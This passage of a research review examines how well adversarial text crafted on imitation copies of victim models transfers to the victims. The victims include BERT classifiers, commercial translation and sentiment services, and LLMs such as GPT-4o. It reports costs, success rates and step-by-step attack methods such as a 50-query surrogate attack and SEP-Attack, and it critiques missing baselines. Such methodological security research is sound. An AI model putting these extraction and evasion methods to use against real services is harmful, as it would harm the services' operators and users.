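| Reviews, 0.5x | 84.2 | 93.3 | 87.3 | 84.6 |
| Reviews, 1x | 85.3 | 94.1 | 88.6 | 88.2 |
| Reviews, 5x | 85.8 | 95.0 | 91.3 | 92.8 |
| News, 0.1x | 79.2 | 88.2 | 89.1 | 18.0 |
| News, 0.5x | 84.2 | 89.8 | 89.8 | 32.9 |
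| News, 1x | 84.2 | 91.1 | 90.5 | 83.1 |
| News, 5x | 85.5 | 93.1 | 92.3 | 87.6 |

Copies made with the victim's own texts were about as accurate as the victims. An outside attacker would rarely have those texts, so the other rows are more realistic. News worked better for copying the news classifier, and reviews worked better for the two review classifiers. Reviews also worked better for Blog, perhaps because blog posts read more like reviews than news. For Blog, 5x news queries gave a slightly worse copy than 1x review queries.

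The failures on Blog at 0.1x occur because a tenth of that training set is only 710 queries, or about 71 for each of the ten topics. A tenth of Yelp's training set is 52,000 queries for two classes. The number of queries per class probably predicts a copy's performance better than the multiple of the training set size does.

He and colleagues estimated costs from the list prices of Google's and IBM's language services, about $1 and $3 per thousand queries respectively. At 1x, copying the Blog classifier would cost $7.10 at Google's price and $21.30 at IBM's, while copying the Yelp classifier would cost $520 and $1,560. The 5x copies would cost five times as much, or about $2,600 for Yelp at Google's price. These estimates cover only the queries, which the researchers sent to their own models, not to either company's service.

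An attacker can also choose queries more carefully. *MeaeQ* (2023) uses a ready-made language model to pick task-relevant texts from a public corpus, then groups similar texts and sends only representative ones to the victim model. On four text classification datasets, this gave better copies of the victim than earlier methods when queries were limited.

For the transfer tests, He and colleagues used only the closer source of query texts for each victim (news for AG News, reviews for the rest) and only the 1x and 5x budgets. They showed that the choice of query texts affects a copy's accuracy, but did not test whether it affects transfer, or whether adversarial text transfers from copies made with the smallest query budgets.

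### How often the misspelt texts fooled the victim

The main attack ran Sun and colleagues' gradient-guided typo search on the copy. In Sun and colleagues' tests, hitting a wrong key did the most damage. Inserting a character did the least, since BERT may split "applee" into much the same pieces as "apple". He and colleagues compared this attack with DeepWordBug, TextFooler and TextBugger, which alters both characters and words. The table shows the percentage of adversarial texts that the victim misclassified. Its first row gives the victim's error rate on unaltered test texts.

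| Attack and query budget | TP-US | Yelp | AG News | Blog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 14.5 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| Gradient-guided typos, 1x | 48.6 | 35.5 | 47.5 | 64.9 |
| Gradient-guided typos, 5x | 47.3 | 43.3 | 53.6 | 76.5 |
| TextFooler, 1x | 27.5 | 17.3 | 18.5 | 34.7 |
| TextFooler, 5x | 27.1 | 21.9 | 24.9 | 64.4 |
| TextBugger, 1x | 21.3 | 16.3 | 16.1 | 41.2 |
| TextBugger, 5x | 21.1 | 21.3 | 24.7 | 62.7 |
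| DeepWordBug, 1x | 18.4 | 18.5 | 25.6 | 52.9 |
| DeepWordBug, 5x | 18.2 | 25.7 | 35.3 | 67.8 |

The Blog classifier was the cheapest to copy and the easiest to fool. One reason may be that it has ten classes, so an altered text can be misclassified in nine ways. Random guessing among equally common classes would misclassify 90% of Blog posts but only 50% of Yelp reviews, so the difference between 64.9% on Blog and 35.5% on Yelp is smaller than it looks.

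It is unclear exactly what these percentages count. He and colleagues' main-text definition of transferability could cover every altered text, but elsewhere they describe it as the percentage of adversarial examples that transfer from the copy to the victim, which suggests only those that fooled the copy. They don't report the success rate on the copy or say whether they removed texts that the victim already got wrong.

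If the figures include texts that the victim misclassified even before they were altered, its ordinary error rate must be subtracted. The typo attack at 1x then added 34.1 percentage points of error on TP-US, 31.1 on Yelp, 42.0 on AG News and 62.0 on Blog. DeepWordBug added only 3.9 points on TP-US, so most of its 18.4% could be errors that the victim would have made anyway. If the researchers excluded those texts, the attack caused the whole 18.4%. *Q-FAKER* (2025), a later study of attacks without queries, avoids this ambiguity by counting a success only if the victim classified the original text correctly.

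Counting only the texts that fool the copy, again without a filter, would make the problem worse. As an invented example, suppose that the TP-US victim and its copy are both wrong on the same 10% of unaltered texts, and that DeepWordBug raises the copy's error rate to 60%. The victim would then have misclassified about 17% of the texts that fool the copy even without an edit, which is nearly the entire reported rate. The TP-US results are therefore much less certain than the typo attack's results on Yelp, AG News and Blog, which are hard to explain this way because those victims made few mistakes on unaltered texts.

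### Missing baselines

He and colleagues call DeepWordBug, TextBugger and TextFooler black-box attacks and the typo search a white-box attack. At the 1x query budget, the typo search was 1.2 to 1.9 times as effective as the best of the other three, and they conclude that having an extracted model greatly improves transfer. But the three black-box attacks appear to have used the same extracted model. Their results change with the number of queries used to train that model (DeepWordBug rose from 25.6% to 35.3% on AG News), which would happen only if the attacks used it.

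If so, the experiment compares a search that uses the copy's gradients with searches that use only its outputs. All four benefit equally from imitation, so their results can't show how much imitation contributes. To measure that, the researchers would have needed to run the same typo search on a BERT classifier trained without the victim's answers.

The experiment is a loose comparison even of search methods, because TextFooler filters its changes for meaning while the typo search does not, and the four attacks may have edited different numbers of words. DeepWordBug transferred more often than TextFooler on AG News and Blog, as the theory predicts if DeepWordBug kept editing after the imitation model's prediction changed. But the two were about equal on Yelp at 1x, and TextFooler transferred more often on TP-US.

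A second missing baseline is random typos, which an attacker could introduce without a surrogate. Sun and colleagues measured this on short film-review sentences, a different dataset from the four above. The table gives BERT's error rate in percent.

| Typos per sentence | In random words | In the words with the largest gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 13.9 | 31.0 |
| 3 | 25.2 | 42.5 |
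| 5 | 39.2 | 46.4 |
| 7 | 48.4 | 47.0 |

Choosing words by their gradients gives a large advantage with one typo, but the advantage disappears by seven. The random column probably overstates what an attacker who can't see the model's output could do, because the search still uses that output to pick the most damaging misspelling of each random word. With ten random typos, accuracy fell well below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, which would be unlikely if the typos were made without feedback.

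The share of the transfer that is due to the surrogate therefore depends on how many typos He and colleagues allowed, and they do not state a limit. In the film-review test, a single typo guided by the victim's own gradients caused errors on 31.0% of texts. Yelp reviews are generally longer, so one typo should matter less, and a transferred attack should do worse than one with direct access. Yet He and colleagues reported a rate of 35.5% on Yelp, which suggests that they either allowed several typos per review or counted only texts that had fooled the copy. *Attackers Can Do Better* makes the same point about images. Stronger changes probably make a high transfer score easier to reach, so studies need an agreed limit before anyone can compare them.

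### More queries

Increasing the number of queries from 1x to 5x raised the transfer of the typo attack by 7.8 points on Yelp, 6.1 on AG News and 11.6 on Blog. On TP-US it fell by 1.3 points, and transfer of the other three attacks also fell slightly. The TP-US copy was already within 0.2 points of the victim's accuracy at 1x, so further queries may have improved it little.

Sampling error could explain the fall on TP-US, but probably not the gains on the other datasets. If He and colleagues attacked every test text, the fall is about one standard error, while each of the three gains is more than three. This calculation leaves out variation between training runs, which could be larger than the sampling error. They report one figure per setting, with no spread across repeated runs.

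They attribute the gains to a more faithful copy. This is plausible, but they measured the copy's accuracy, not its agreement with the victim, and a copy can become more accurate without becoming more faithful. Xu, He and colleagues (2021), including three of the same researchers, demonstrated this later that year in *Student Surpasses Teacher*. They trained a BERT victim on long film reviews and copied it using sentences about finance. The victim labelled 74.9% of the financial test sentences correctly and the copy 83.6%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 8.7% of them. Copying two victims at once, one built on BERT and one on RoBERTa, raised the copy's accuracy to 90.5%.

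Agreement on ordinary text would not show how well attacks transfer, either. In *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2023) separately measured adversarial fidelity, the share of adversarial examples to which the copy and the victim give the same label. They copied commercial services that recognize sentiment in text and emotion in faces. Semi-supervised learning, which also trains the copy on inputs the victim never labelled, reduced the number of queries needed but lowered adversarial fidelity. Adding adversarial examples to the queries could raise adversarial fidelity, but it barely improved agreement on ordinary inputs and sometimes reduced it. A copy that needs fewer queries or is more accurate may therefore be worse for crafting attacks.

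More queries also give the imitation model more training text for the task. A news classifier trained on five times as many articles would probably become a better surrogate even with labels from human annotators instead of the victim. The gain from 1x to 5x therefore reflects both learning the task better and learning this particular victim better.

Across datasets, a copy closer to its victim in accuracy did not always produce better transfer. At 1x, the Blog copy was 8.9 points less accurate than its victim and the Yelp copy only 1.5 points less, but texts from the Blog copy fooled their victim almost twice as often. The victim's fragility and number of classes may matter more than the quality of the copy. This agrees with the linear theory, in which the damage grows with the size of the victim's gradients.

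### Different architectures

An attacker who doesn't know what kind of model the victim is will often build the copy from a different kind. He et al. tested this on AG News with two sizes of BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and XLNet. RoBERTa has nearly the same design as BERT but was pretrained for longer on more text, while XLNet was pretrained on a different task. The table gives accuracy and transfer rate in percent for copies trained at 1x.

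| Victim | Copy | Copy's accuracy | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 91.0 | 59.3 |
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 90.5 | 47.5 |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 89.9 | 42.7 |
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 90.7 | 37.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | BERT-base | 89.5 | 36.4 |
| XLNet-base | BERT-base | 89.3 | 34.4 |
| XLNet-large | BERT-base | 89.7 | 32.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | BERT-base | 89.7 | 27.7 |

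The accuracies differ by less than two points, while the highest transfer rate is more than twice the lowest. The architecture of the copy and the victim strongly affected whether attacks transferred but hardly affected how well the copy learned the task. Consistent with this, Liang and colleagues found that on commercial services the copy's architecture had only a limited effect on how closely it imitated the victim, and that pretraining mattered more.

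Of the two copies of the BERT-base victim, the BERT-large copy was slightly more accurate than the BERT-base copy (90.7% against 90.5%), but its adversarial texts transferred less often (37.2% against 47.5%). The difference in accuracy is about three of the 1,457 test articles, so the copies were in effect equally good classifiers. An attacker who chose the more accurate copy would have had a transfer rate about ten percentage points lower.

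Another possible explanation for that loss is that BERT-large is harder to fool with typos. Fewer of the texts crafted on it would then be adversarial, and this alone would lower a rate calculated over all altered texts. He and colleagues do not report the success rate on each copy, which would settle the question. However, the 59.3% transfer from a BERT-large copy to a BERT-large victim makes this explanation less likely, since it shows that texts crafted on a BERT-large copy can be very effective.

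Image classifiers show a similar pattern. *Army of Thieves* (2023) describes copies of the ResNet-34 network that matched its accuracy and closely agreed with its predictions. Adversarial images transferred less often from copies with three quite different designs (52% to 60%) than from copies with a matching design. The paper attributes this to differences between the decision boundaries, which ordinary test images do not reveal.

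He and colleagues infer from the 59.3% that more capable models are more vulnerable, but the other results in their table suggest the opposite. Against texts from a BERT-base copy, the large victim was less vulnerable than the base victim in every family: 42.7% against 47.5% for BERT, 27.7% against 36.4% for RoBERTa, and 32.7% against 34.4% for XLNet. The large BERT victim was more vulnerable than the base one only when the copy was large too. Since the order of the two BERT victims depends on which copy the attacker used, the match between copy and victim must matter as well as the victim's own fragility.

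It is harder to tell which part of the match matters. BERT-base and BERT-large share a vocabulary but differ in size and pretrained weights, so tokenization cannot explain the losses between them. RoBERTa and XLNet also split words differently from BERT, and a typo that breaks a word badly for BERT may harm them less. This would fit Yuan and colleagues' finding that tokenization affected transfer more than architecture did. But RoBERTa and XLNet may simply cope better with misspellings from any source. Separating these explanations would require sending all the victims the same random typos.

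Sun and colleagues tested a more extreme mismatch by applying typos chosen using BERT to two recurrent networks with whole-word embeddings, one of which also used character information. Five typos raised the networks' error rates from about 14% to 24%, compared with a rise from 7% to 46% for BERT itself. Neither network had imitated BERT, so the experiment tests transfer between dissimilar models.

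An attacker who does not know the victim's architecture can craft each text against several surrogates at once. According to Liu and colleagues, the few recent transfer attacks designed for text all use such ensembles. The experiments by He and colleagues did not, so this attacker might do better than the lower rows of the table suggest.

### Victims that are large language models

Many newer classifiers are zero-shot, meaning they have no task-specific training. The user gives a large language model an instruction, a list of classes and a text, and maps its written output to a class. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) studies victims of this type. Against them, the attacker loses several advantages it had in the BERT experiments. The victim's weights may not be public, so the copy can't start from them. The victim often returns only a hard label, and it may return a word that was not on the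 list, such as "happy" when the options included "joy".

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, designed an attack for these conditions. It uses just 50 of the texts that the attacker wants to alter:

1. Ask the victim to label the 50 texts.
2. Convert each text and its label into vectors, join them, and sort the results into three clusters.
3. Train a 12-layer network to predict a text's cluster. This network is the surrogate, and it never needs to know the victim's exact list of classes.
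4. For each text, find the cluster farthest from it in meaning, and replace words with the synonyms that most raise the surrogate's probability for that cluster.
5. Stop when the surrogate's prediction changes or the text's similarity to the original drops below 0.94.

The victims included GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two since-superseded OpenAI models. The tasks were to label Twitter messages with one of six emotions and to rate film reviews on a five-step scale. An attack succeeds if it changes the victim's label. The table gives success rates in percent, first when the attacker sends one altered version of each text and then when the attacker sends five and needs only one to work. For comparison, the last column shows CE Attack, which queried the victim directly 12 to 17 times per text.

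| Task and victim | One version | Five versions | CE Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions, GPT-4o | 40.8 | 63.7 | 58.0 |
| Emotions, GPT-4.1 | 50.3 | 75.2 | 60.3 |
| Film reviews, GPT-4o | 32.0 | 56.1 | 55.6 |
| Film reviews, GPT-4.1 | 50.8 | 80.7 | 66.8 |

The surrogate attack was less successful than the direct attack with one attempt but more successful with five, though only barely for GPT-4o on film reviews. Even with five attempts, it needed fewer queries per text. It also worked on smaller fine-tuned victims. With one altered version of each film review, it changed the label of a DistilBERT classifier 50.6% of the time and of a RoBERTa classifier 42.5% of the time.

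These rates are not comparable with those of He and colleagues. Wang and colleagues compare the victim's new label with its old one, which keeps the victim's ordinary mistakes from counting as successes. But a change from "positive" to "very positive" counts as a success, although it would matter little to most users. Language models can also be inconsistent between neighbouring labels, and some answers might have changed after any rewording. Like the BERT experiment, this one has no baseline of random substitutions to show how many.

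The surrogate may also have learned little about the victim. Training used batches of 32 texts and three passes over the data, so 50 texts allow only about six weight updates. Wang and colleagues did find that success fell by 23 to 26 points on average with surrogates that had not learned from the victim's labels, but those surrogates also differed in other ways, including which classes they predicted.

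Part of the attack's success comes from pushing the text towards the farthest cluster. Wang and colleagues did this because an attack that stops as soon as the surrogate's prediction changes may not fool the victim. On the emotion task, it raised average success against the two GPT models from 37.1% to 45.5%. Using four clusters instead of two, which puts the farthest one at a greater distance, raised average success across both tasks from 38.0% to 50.4%. Average similarity to the original texts also fell from 0.976 to 0.947, so some of the extra successes may be texts whose meaning had changed.

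## Comparisons with surrogates that never queried the victim

Part of the transfer from an imitation model may have nothing to do with imitation, since some victims make mistakes after almost any edit and an independent surrogate may find many of the same weak points. Let $T_{\text{im}}$ be the victim's error rate on texts crafted on an imitation model, $T_{\text{ind}}$ its error rate on texts crafted on an independent surrogate, and $T_{\text{rand}}$ its error rate on texts with equally heavy random edits. Then

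$$T_{\text{im}} = \underbrace{T_{\text{rand}}}_{\text{fragile victim}} + \underbrace{(T_{\text{ind}} - T_{\text{rand}})}_{\text{knowledge of the task}} + \underbrace{(T_{\text{im}} - T_{\text{ind}})}_{\text{imitation}}.$$

If the three rates were 50%, 35% and 15% (invented figures), imitation would account for 15 of the 50 percentage points, or 30% of the transfer. He and colleagues measured only $T_{\text{im}}$. Wallace and colleagues also used independent models to craft attacks, but their victims were translation systems.

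### Copies of translation systems

The attack on translation follows the same three steps as the attack on classifiers. A translation system chooses one token at a time from a vocabulary of thousands, so it in effect makes a series of classifications. The commercial services in this study returned only the finished translation, which corresponds to a hard label.

Wallace and colleagues judged their copies by BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many of its words and short word sequences also appear in a reference translation, usually one written by a human. When the reference is the victim's output, BLEU measures how closely the copy agrees with the victim.

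They began with their own German-to-English victim, trained on transcripts of TED talks. It was a Transformer, the same type of network as BERT and most translation systems of the time.

| Model | BLEU against human translations | BLEU against the victim's output |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | 34.6 | |
| Copy, same architecture and texts | 34.4 | 69.7 |
| Copy, same architecture, other texts | 33.9 | 67.7 |
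| Copy, other architecture, same texts | 34.2 | 66.2 |
| Copy, other architecture and texts | 33.8 | 63.2 |
| Independent, same architecture and data | not reported | 62.1 |

All the copies translated nearly as well as the victim, but some agreed with it more than others. The copy with a different architecture and different texts agreed with the victim barely more than an independent model did. However, the independent model had an advantage that an outsider would lack, because it was trained on the victim's own data and differed from the victim only in its random starting point.

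Wallace and colleagues then copied the English-to-German services of Google, Bing and Systran. They sent each service about 4.5 million English sentences from WMT14, a public collection of translated texts, and trained a large Transformer on the returned translations. They estimated that the queries would cost $12,803 for Google and $6,000 for Bing at list prices. Their copies came within 0.6 BLEU of the originals on news text and within 0.9 on TED talks.

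| | Google | Bing | Systran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, news | 32.0 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Copy, news | 31.5 | 32.4 | 27.6 |
| Service, TED talks | 32.0 | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Copy, TED talks | 31.1 | 32.0 | 31.4 |
| Copy against the service's output, news | 65.6 | 67.7 | 69.0 |

### The attacks of April 2020

Wallace and colleagues sent two kinds of attack to all three services. In a targeted flip, the search changes the input until one chosen word in the imitation model's translation turns into its opposite. The search was not allowed to insert the opposite word or a synonym of it. One hand-picked example of a similar attack changed "100°F" to "102°F" in a cry for help, and Google's German translation then gave the temperature as 22°C.

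The malicious nonsense attack replaces as many input tokens as it can while keeping the imitation model's translation the same, so that gibberish could produce a threatening or vulgar translation. For the measurements, both attacks started from the same 200 news sentences. All figures are percentages.

| | Google | Bing | Systran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips: success rate on the copy | 87.5 | 79.5 | 77.0 |
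| Flips: input tokens changed | 10.1 | 10.7 | 13.3 |
| Flips: transfer rate | 22.0 | 12.0 | 23.0 |
| Nonsense: success rate on the copy | 88.0 | 90.5 | 91.0 |
| Nonsense: input tokens changed | 34.3 | 29.2 | 37.4 |
| Nonsense: transfer rate | 17.5 | 14.5 | 11.0 |

The copies were almost as good as the services, yet at least three quarters of the attacks failed to transfer. One possible reason, based on the linear theory, is that both searches leave the input close to the copy's boundary. Each flip search stops as soon as the copy makes the desired mistake, and each nonsense search stops just before the copy's translation changes. A flip also counts only if the service makes one particular mistake, whereas most attacks on classifiers succeed with any wrong class. Closer agreement between copy and service did not reliably improve transfer. The Systran copy agreed best with its service and had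 the highest transfer rate for flips, but the lowest for nonsense.

Wallace and colleagues define the transfer rate as the share of successful attacks on the copy that also succeed on the service, but their figures do not quite fit this definition. A success rate of 87.5% on 200 sentences means 175 successful attacks, and no whole number out of 175 gives the 22.0% reported for Google. All six rates are multiples of half a percentage point, as they would be if the denominator were all 200 sentences. In that case, about 25% of the successful attacks on the copy transferred to Google.

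They also searched for phrases that spoil the translation of any sentence. After they added such a phrase, Systran's translations scored 5.46 BLEU against its original ones. Two random strings of the same length gave scores of 62.2 and 58.8, so random edits can't explain this result. A phrase found on an independent surrogate might have worked too, but they did not report testing one.

### How much the copies added

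Wallace and colleagues tested an independent surrogate for Google, a large Transformer trained on the WMT14 data with its human translations. Attacks crafted on it transferred to Google 8.8% of the time, "about half as often" as those from the imitation model.

They do not say which attack this was. If it was malicious nonsense, imitation raised the rate from 8.8% to 17.5% and accounted for half of the transfer. If it was targeted flips, imitation raised the rate from 8.8% to 22.0% and accounted for 60% of the transfer. They may also have pooled the two attacks, since 35 successes in 400 attempts would be 8.75%. Each rate comes from about 200 attacks, so even the smaller gap is about 2.6 standard errors and is unlikely to be due to chance.

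This comparison is close to a proper control. Both surrogates seem to have had the same architecture and been trained on the same English sentences, with German translations from different sources. But Wallace and colleagues do not report how well the independent model translated or how often the attacks fooled it. A weaker translator might be a worse surrogate for reasons unrelated to imitation. Wallace and colleagues also note that machine translations are simpler than human ones and easier to learn from. A model trained on any good system's output might therefore have beaten the independent one. Sending Google the attacks crafted on the Bing copy would have tested this.

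The other comparison comes from the TED talk simulation, which tested a defence. Without the defence, malicious nonsense crafted on an imitation model fooled the victim 38% of the time. It transferred between two models trained on separate halves of the data 11.5% of the time. At face value, imitation accounts for 70% of the transfer.

Wallace and colleagues call the 11.5% "a very rough baseline", and it is probably too low. The imitation model was trained on all of the victim's training sentences, while the two independent models were each trained on half as many, with none in common. More data and shared sentences could both raise transfer even without imitation. The 11.5% also comes from a different victim, which may have been easier or harder to fool than the one used for the 38%. The independent model in the first table would have been a better control because it had the victim's architecture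 and all of its data, but Wallace and colleagues report only how often it agreed with the victim, not whether attacks on one would fool the other.

Imitation probably accounts for a smaller share of transfer between text classifiers, for several reasons:

- **Information per query.** A hard label from a two-class classifier carries at most one bit. By the same bound, each token from a vocabulary of 32,768 carries up to 15 bits, so even a short translation can reveal far more about the victim. (The true figure is much lower than the bound, because language is predictable.)
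- **Room to differ.** A sentence has many acceptable translations, and a copy can learn which ones its victim prefers. Two accurate sentiment classifiers give the same answer to most reviews anyway.
- **Pretraining.** Starting from the same public BERT as the victim may already give an independent surrogate some of the similarity that a translation copy had to learn from the victim's answers.

These are arguments about what to expect, and none of them gives a number for classifiers.

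### Text classifiers attacked with no victim outputs

Several studies have measured how often adversarial text transfers from surrogates built without querying the victim. Yuan and colleagues studied 63 news and film-review classifiers, none of which learned from another's output. On news, synonym swaps crafted on a recurrent or convolutional network fooled other networks of the same type 42% to 45% of the time, and recurrent or convolutional networks of a different type 33% to 39% of the time. These swaps fooled BERT-family classifiers only 17% to 19% of the time, compared with 39.6% for swaps crafted on other members of that family.

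In He and colleagues' tests, TextFooler attacks transferred from an imitation model to a BERT news classifier 18.5% to 24.9% of the time, less often than the attacks in Yuan and colleagues' tests. This difference does not measure the effect of imitation, because TextFooler applies a stricter filter for meaning and Yuan and colleagues counted only texts that had fooled the source model.

Yuan and colleagues also used their surrogates to derive general rules for replacing words. They combined six models, measured how much each synonym swap reduced the group's confidence in the correct class, and averaged the result over the training texts. An attacker can then apply the highest-ranked swaps to a new text without running any model. For comparison, they derived cruder rules from word counts alone. These rules replace a word typical of the correct class with a synonym typical of another class.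 For example, "brilliant" becomes "brainy", which seems to have appeared only in negative reviews in the training set.

The table gives success rates in percent when each attack could change up to 30% of the words. The direct query attacks used about 100 to 500 queries per text.

| Attack | News, all 63 models | News, BERT | Films, all 63 models | Films, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules from six surrogates | 69.0 | 33.0 | 87.7 | 58.3 |
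| Rules from word counts | 39.6 | 19.7 | 79.0 | 45.1 |
| Direct, greedy search | 69.1 | 33.2 | 92.0 | 78.5 |
| Direct, genetic search | 82.4 | 65.5 | 95.8 | 92.8 |

On news, the rules from surrogates did as well as a greedy search that queried the victim about 175 times per text. On film reviews, even word counts achieved most of the search's effect. An attacker can therefore learn a good deal about a classifier's weaknesses from its training data, without a neural surrogate.

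However, these results favor the attacker. All 63 victims were trained on the same data the attacker used, and the averages over all models include the six used to make the rules. Changing 30% of the words is also heavy editing for a short review, and there is no baseline that substitutes random synonyms. Yuan and colleagues repeated the process on a task where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and tested the resulting rules on three models not used to make them. The rules fooled these models 68% to 74% of the time, about as often as TextFooler did by querying them directly (68% to 76%).

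An attacker may not need the victim's training data either. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) describes short phrases that mislead a sentiment classifier when added to any text. Phrases crafted on a recurrent network cut the accuracy of a separately trained BERT classifier by 14% to 51%. They also cut the accuracy of another recurrent network, trained on a different set of film reviews, by 18% to 34%.

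### SEP-Attack

The highest rates without imitation come from SEP-Attack, which Liu and colleagues published in 2026. To attack BERT, they combined ALBERT and RoBERTa, which are relatives of BERT, with a recurrent and a convolutional network. The method weights the four models in several ways and searches for synonym swaps under each weighting. It deliberately exceeds a set limit on changes, then restores the original words that matter least until the text is within the limit. Finally, it ranks the results and sends the ten best to the victim.

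The table gives success rates in percent against BERT on texts that BERT had classified correctly. The direct attacks could use up to 100 queries per text, and the last row gives the best of six results for each dataset.

| Attack | Short film reviews | News | Yelp | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-Attack, 10 texts | 70.2 | 58.8 | 93.0 | 99.1 |
| Yuan and colleagues' rules, 10 texts | 38.0 | 22.4 | 42.7 | 25.9 |
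| Best direct attack, 100 queries | 63.1 | 40.5 | 45.9 | 45.4 |

An attack counts as a success if any of the ten texts fools the victim, so these are not ordinary transfer rates. If each text had the same independent chance $p$ of working, the success rate would be $1 - (1-p)^{10}$, and a $p$ of only 8.5% would produce the reported 58.8%. Variants of one text tend to succeed or fail together, so the real chance per text is probably higher, but it can't be calculated from the published rate. The comparison with direct attacks also depends on the limit of 100 queries. TextFooler had a success rate of only 7.1% on the long reviews here, but Jin and colleagues let it use more than 1,000 queries on similar reviews.

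The theoretical reason for the ranking step was to search for broad low points in the surrogates' confidence, but this search made little difference. Without it, the attack's success rate on news fell from 58.8% to 58.4%, or about two texts.

Liu and colleagues also attacked sentiment services with 100 Yelp reviews. SEP-Attack succeeded 75.3% of the time against Google Cloud and 64.1% against Alibaba Cloud, while the best direct attacks reached 37.1% and 59.8%. Against three older language models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5), it succeeded 32% to 42% of the time on news and 64% to 73% on Yelp. These victims are more realistic than the BERT classifiers, because their owners are unlikely to have trained them on the same data as the surrogates. An attacker who can send ten versions of each text may therefore have little need for an imitation model. But Liu and colleagues did not test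 whether adding an imitation of the victim to their four surrogates would improve the attack.

### Random changes to network traffic

None of these studies of text classifiers reports how the same victims respond to equally heavy random synonym swaps. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (Li, 2026) does include a random baseline, but it studies a related problem, attacks on language models that sort network connections into normal traffic and types of attack. Each connection is a list of numbers, such as packet counts and durations, that a program writes into a text prompt. The attack changes the numbers that the sender controls, not the wording.

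The surrogate was XGBoost, a model made of many decision trees, which was trained on public data without querying the victims. Li tested seven language models on five datasets and kept the 27 combinations that classified ordinary traffic well enough. A gradient-style attack had an average success rate of 28.6% to 69.1%, depending on the dataset. The rates include only connections that the victim had classified correctly, and an answer outside the list of classes counts as an error.

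Similarity to the surrogate did not explain these rates. On the RT-IoT2022 dataset, another decision-tree model agreed with the surrogate on 93% of ordinary inputs, yet the attack fooled it only 7.5% of the time. The language models agreed with the surrogate on at most 68% of inputs on any dataset, and the same attack fooled them 54.0% of the time. The choice of surrogate also had little effect on the success rate. Across eight combinations of dataset and language model, attacks crafted on XGBoost, a neural network and a logistic regression succeeded on average 50.1%, 49.6% and 50.5% of the time, respectively.

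Li then compared guided changes with random changes of the same size on one language model, Llama 3 8B. On RT-IoT2022, guided changes succeeded 60.7% of the time and random ones 45.2%. On HIKARI-2021, the rates were 12.6% and 8.9%. Random changes therefore achieved 70% to 75% of the guided success rate. When Li wrote the same numbers into the prompt as JSON, random changes did at least as well as guided ones. Most of this "transfer" seems to come from fragile victims. Odd-looking numbers may be part of the cause, since the attack can turn a packet count into a fraction. On another dataset, rounding such values reduced success by 22% to 26% for larger changes.

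Misspellings and synonyms may affect classifiers differently from altered numbers. Still, a transfer rate of 45% could mostly mean that the victim is easy to fool, and only a random baseline would rule this out.

### The missing control

An experiment that isolates imitation would keep the architecture, the texts and the attack the same and change only the source of the labels:

1. Train a victim, and set aside labelled texts that it has never seen.
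2. Fine-tune two surrogates on those texts from the same public BERT. One learns the victim's outputs and the other learns the human labels.
3. Choose new texts that the victim classifies correctly. Run the same attack on both surrogates with the same limit on edits, and make a third set of altered texts at random.
4. Send all three sets to the victim, and report the success rate on each surrogate as well as the transfer rates.

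Hard and soft labels need separate tests. He and colleagues' news classifier was right on 94.5% of test articles, so its hard labels would differ from the human ones on only about 5.5% of similar texts. A surrogate trained on those hard labels may well turn out nearly identical to one trained on human labels. The classifier's soft labels would differ from the human labels on every text, so imitation would have more chance to affect the surrogate.

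But soft labels from any good model might make a better surrogate than human labels. To separate this effect from imitation, a researcher could train two victims independently, copy both with the same queries, and test each copy's adversarial texts on both victims. If a copy's texts fool the victim it imitated more often than the other, that difference is due to imitation. This design would also work when the queries are random strings of words, which have no human labels.

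Each surrogate also needs several training runs. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) trained 102 image networks of the same design on the same data, then used two as surrogates to attack the other 100. The two surrogates differed only in their random starting weights, yet their overall agreement was only about 80%. The amount of training matters too. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) reports that stopping the training of image surrogates early improved transfer by seven to ten percentage points over earlier methods. Wallace and colleagues found that a copy can learn faster than its victim did from the same sentences, so an equal number of training steps may not leave two surrogates equally well trained. A careful study would compare them at several stages of training.

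A limited search found no study that made this comparison for text classifiers. The closest work is on proving that a model was stolen. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) describes one such method, which compares extracted models, trained on the original model's labels, with independent models, trained on the true labels. *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum, 2019) introduced the method. It used images and worked in the reverse direction, crafting adversarial examples on the original model and testing them on the extracted and independent models.

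An existing method looks for images near the original model's decision boundary. The extracted models made the same mistake as the original on 17.61% of these images, and the independent models did so on 16.29%, so imitation added only 1.3 points. However, both rates are low for a ten-class task, and attacks that stop near a boundary should transfer poorly in any case.

Lukas and colleagues then used 18 copies and 18 independent models to search for images that would fool copies but not independent models. On new models, these images worked 85% of the time on copies and 42% of the time on independent models. Copies therefore inherit some weaknesses that independent models lack, but an attacker may need to search for them specifically. Larger changes to the images raised the rates to 98% and 75%, narrowing the gap from 43 points to 23. If text behaves similarly, imitation should matter most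 when the attacker can make only a few edits.

The nearest experiment on text is also about ownership. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, altered multiple-choice questions so that a language model, Mistral 7B, would pick a particular wrong answer. They then trained another model, Llama 2 7B, on Mistral's hard-label answers to 2,472 ordinary questions. The student's agreement with Mistral rose from 49% to 68%. Its score for falling for the altered questions, measured as AUC, rose from 0.31 to 0.88. (AUC is roughly the chance that the student picks the planted answers more often than an unrelated model does, so 0.5 means no difference.)

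The student had never seen an altered question, so it acquired this weakness from ordinary answers. But Wu and colleagues compared it only with the same model before training. Training also raised the student's accuracy from 53% to 69%, and learning the task may have been enough to make it respond more like Mistral. A student trained on the correct answers to the same 2,472 questions would have shown whether Mistral's own answers were responsible.

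## Tests on hate speech detectors in use, and a replication

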